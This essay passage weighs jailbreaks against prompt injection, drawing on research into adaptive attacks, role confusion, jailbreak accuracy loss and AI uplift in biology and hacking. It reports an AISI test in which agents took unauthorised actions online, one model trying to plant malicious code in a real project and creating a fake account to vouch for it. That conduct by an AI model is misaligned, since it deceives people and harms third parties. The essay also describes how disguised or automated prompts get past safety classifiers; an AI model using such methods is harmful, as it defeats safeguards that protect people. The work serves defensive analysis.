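The two attacks have more in common technically than Willison's ranking might suggest. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and got past most defences more than 90% of the time. The two designed mainly against jailbreaks did no better than the rest. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, people beat every defence they faced.

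The defenses tested were mostly research prototypes and off-the-shelf filters, and the attackers had plenty of computing power, so the layered safeguards on Fable 5 may not fall as easily. But the results do show that a test with fixed attacks, such as FAR.AI's, can prove little.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why both prompt injections and jailbreaks work. Applications label each piece of text with its source, such as the developer, the user, an outside document or the model's own reasoning. The researchers measured models' internal activity to find out which source a model attributed text to. The style of the text often had more influence than the label, so text that imitated a trusted source got some of that source's authority. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the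 model was least confused about the source and 70% when it was most confused. In a similar test with jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 9% to 90%.

This finding weakens Willison's claim that prompt injection is not an attack on the model itself, because at least part of the flaw is in the model, even though the harm happens in the application. However, Ye and colleagues measured internal activity in only four mid-sized models, and they apply their explanation only to jailbreaks that impersonate a trusted source. That excludes the pupil's request for a scene with an essay in it, which did not impersonate anyone.

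Because the two problems share a cause, work on one may help with the other, even if their harms aren't equal. Willison himself wrote in 2024 that attackers can use jailbreaking techniques to break defences against prompt injection. So a company that neglected jailbreaks because it thought they only produced embarrassing screenshots might leave its email assistant easier to hijack.

### When the model can act

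Willison ranked the two problems in 2024, when a jailbreak usually produced only text. Many models now work as agents that can run programs, browse the web and change accounts. A user who jailbreaks an agent may get it to act against other people, which would harm more than the developer's reputation. NIST's 2025 guide warns that users can manipulate an agent's tools and perhaps compromise the systems behind it.

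How much this changes depends on whose agent it is. If a company runs an agent with access to other people's accounts, a user who talks it into misusing that access gets something no other model could provide. In a case Willison reported in June 2026, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link them to a new email address. They hardly needed to trick the bot, and Willison thought the attack barely qualified as prompt injection. It wasn't much of a jailbreak either, but the attackers were the bot's users and the victims were other people. The case fits his principle that damage depends on access, but it contradicts his assumption that the dangerous attacker is an outsider.

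The remedy is the same for both kinds of attacker. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison admits that the lethal trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomes Meta's broader "Rule of Two", which had just been published. It says that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: handling untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Meta's own support bot apparently had all three properties.

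An agent that needs all three is supposed to have a person or some other reliable check approve its actions. But people may be a weak safeguard. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command partway through a session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, which still fails Willison's standard.

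None of this helps when the attacker runs the agent, because the attacker decides what it may do. A jailbreak then gives the attacker a skilled agent, though not access to anyone's account. An AISI test in July 2026 suggests what such an agent might do. AISI had turned off the agents' cyber safeguards and given them internet access, and it found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created a second account to vouch for it. AISI knows of no harm that resulted. Nobody had jailbroken the model or asked it to attack the project, but a criminal with a good enough jailbreak could request such an attack.

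Willison's ranking still seems right for most people who build or use AI assistants, because they have more to fear from a malicious email than from a stranger's jailbreak. But napalm is no longer a good example of the worst a jailbreak could do. A jailbreak that let a criminal use the best closed models to break into networks could hurt more people than most prompt injections, including people who don't use AI.

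## Do jailbreaks let attackers do harm they could not otherwise do?

In February 2024, a group of 25 researchers that included Narayanan set out a method for assessing marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were writing about open-weight models, and asked what those add to closed models and older technology. Their method also works for jailbreaks if the comparison is with everything an attacker could use without one. It has six steps:

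1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without the models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the harm, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

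The team tried this on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. They judged the added risk to be low for the first, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools first. The team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with an open-weight model, while language models were already helping defenders test more of their code.

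The second was sexual images of real people made without their consent. These existed long before, and a single Telegram bot using older techniques had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use it without skill, sometimes on a phone. There were already real victims, and the team judged the added risk to be considerable. They thought the best remaining defence was acting against the distribution of the specialised models and the images. This harm is serious, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because safeguards on open models are so easy to remove.

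Both findings are about models from early 2024. The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. All of these assumptions are now disputed. The June 2026 order against Fable 5, for example, took one of the best tools away from defenders.

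Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to demonstrate an added risk. Sceptics should be cautious too, since a missing comparison doesn't show that the risk is low. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

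### Are jailbroken answers any good?

Most jailbreak tests leave open whether the answers are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and then jailbreaking them. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

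A jailbroken model's accuracy is measured only on the questions it answers. One attack reduced a Llama model's accuracy on maths problems by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. In another example, a jailbroken model worked through a sum about smuggled goods in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. The largest Llama model lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

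A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic got a different result in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers, on five Claude models answering multiple-choice biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Many of the jailbreaks disguised the question in a code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Differences in the jailbreaks and models tested may explain why the two teams disagree about capable models. Nikolić and colleagues used older models, and their most damaging attacks had another AI rewrite the request, which may confuse a strong model as much as a weak one.

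A serious attacker will pick the best jailbreak, so an average over 28 of them is also a poor guide to what that attacker can do. Most of the 28 almost never got past Anthropic's classifiers. Some elaborate codes often did, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack evaded the classifiers for 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making their models much less capable. This finding is easier to believe because Anthropic would surely have preferred the opposite one.

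A jailbroken model that can choose the right option in a biology test may still be unable to give someone a plan that works. The jailbreak tax was higher for questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. So the loss in answer quality no longer offers much protection when an attacker wants facts, but it may still offer some when the attacker wants a long piece of work done.

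### Is laboratory work the real obstacle?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued, partly in response to a study OpenAI published in early 2024, that a lack of information is not what holds bioterrorists back. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to research the steps towards a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and the internet and some with the internet alone. The people with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor praised OpenAI for comparing the model with the internet, but objected that making a weapon takes far more than a few hours of searching. The study did not address whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, materials and equipment.

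In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group finished the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

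Those percentages represent only four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it, too few to clearly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The AI group got further through almost every stage of the work, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

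Some of the AI group's failures also came from bad plans rather than poor lab technique. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people as asking for the right DNA, of whom only 12 made the product, a success rate of 21%. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, but models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

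Seventeen people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill matters. But the 2025 result partly reflects how good the models were at the time, and later models may be better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. Automation might also reduce the skill needed. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. People still had to build it, prepare the chemicals and deal with some equipment failures, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous there.

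AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

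Of the participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. These novices hardly needed a jailbreak, as the sceptics would say, but only because the safeguards of mid-2025 blocked so little. A jailbreak makes more difference where developers have since blocked the same questions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### Plans, expertise and the right comparison

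Developers' own trials mostly ask people to write a plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials like this showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. The institute listed no comparable trial from the other six developers it examined.

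Anthropic ran a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's evaluations, gives average scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using the model as an agent. That is a large improvement, but the plans written with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, any of which might have stopped a real attempt.

People with some scientific training may be a greater concern than complete novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model also gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgement. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able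 to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, according to *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique that asks the company for larger human trials.

Most of these trials have the wrong control group for judging how much a jailbreak matters. They compare a model with the internet, but the relevant comparison is between the best closed model, less any jailbreak tax, and the best open-weight one. The developer Reflection made nearly this comparison in November 2026, when it tested whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than the existing open model Kimi K3 did. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small trial with no laboratory work and no statistically significant result.

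The biology evidence therefore doesn't support dismissing jailbreaks, but it also doesn't show that a jailbreak would let a novice make a weapon. The person most likely to benefit is probably someone with some training and access to a laboratory. None of these trials tested such people on laboratory work.

### What the safeguards against hacking hold back

Hacking requires no laboratory work, and the gap between models can be enormous. The best example is the AISI network that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take over but both of its successors did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network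 on Its Own?* (2026). No model had completed an earlier AISI simulation, of a small and weakly defended network, until April.

Under the 2024 framework, someone who could otherwise use only GPT-5.6 Sol would go from no successes to near-certain success on this task. Open-weight models may catch up after some months, but AISI cautions that its earlier estimates of the lag do not predict whether they will match the more recent jumps in ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

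However, AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off, no active defenders and a setup error that helped the models. The test therefore measures what an attacker might gain from a perfect jailbreak against a target that no one is actively defending, but it does not show that anyone has such a jailbreak.

Jailbreaking a model for a long attack is harder than for a single question, because the safeguards get many chances to catch it. Suppose a jailbreak gets each exchange past a classifier 99% of the time, and the attack takes 300 exchanges (both numbers are invented). If the exchanges are independent, the whole attack goes unblocked only about 5% of the time. An attacker can retry a blocked step, but every block gives the company another reason to look at the account. With these blocks and the 40% loss in Anthropic's preliminary agent test, a jailbroken Astra would probably do much worse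 than 12 out of 12, though it could still do much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero.

### What would count as a real case?

Willison said in March 2024 that he had heard of no real crime made possible by a jailbreak. Models could not yet carry out attacks like these, so his remark is weak evidence about 2026. But a news report that a criminal used AI would refute him only if it also showed that the criminal got past a safeguard, that the model added something the criminal couldn't easily have got elsewhere, and that damage followed.

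Some well-known cases meet only part of this test. In the Fable 5 episode, researchers got past a safeguard, but nobody was harmed and other models could do the same work. The people who took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot did real damage, but they barely had to bypass any safeguards. The people who made sexual images in the 2024 study harmed others with a tool that greatly increased what they could do, but it was an open model whose safeguards they could simply remove.

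Outsiders often can't check whether someone used a jailbreak or what the model contributed, because the AI company has the logs. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to judge how well they were detecting misuse. They gave one exception, a post about Microsoft and OpenAI's efforts to disrupt hacking groups that used language models. Companies also have mixed motives for publishing such cases, which advertise their monitoring but may reveal that their safeguards failed.

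According to MIT Technology Review's Japanese-language article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. These requests show that some people are interested, whatever their reasons, but not that they got useful answers or acted on them. The article also says that many scientists consider the current protections sufficient.

These arguments are all about people who want to hurt someone else. A user in despair might also talk a chatbot out of its refusal to discuss methods of suicide, and here the sceptics' usual replies are much weaker. It matters little that the information was available elsewhere if this person would not have looked for it, and there is no later safeguard, such as an email scanner or a software patch, to prevent the harm. A jailbreak could therefore make a great deal of difference to this user, who is less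 like a determined attacker with a budget than like the casual users against whom Narayanan and his co-authors thought alignment was very useful.
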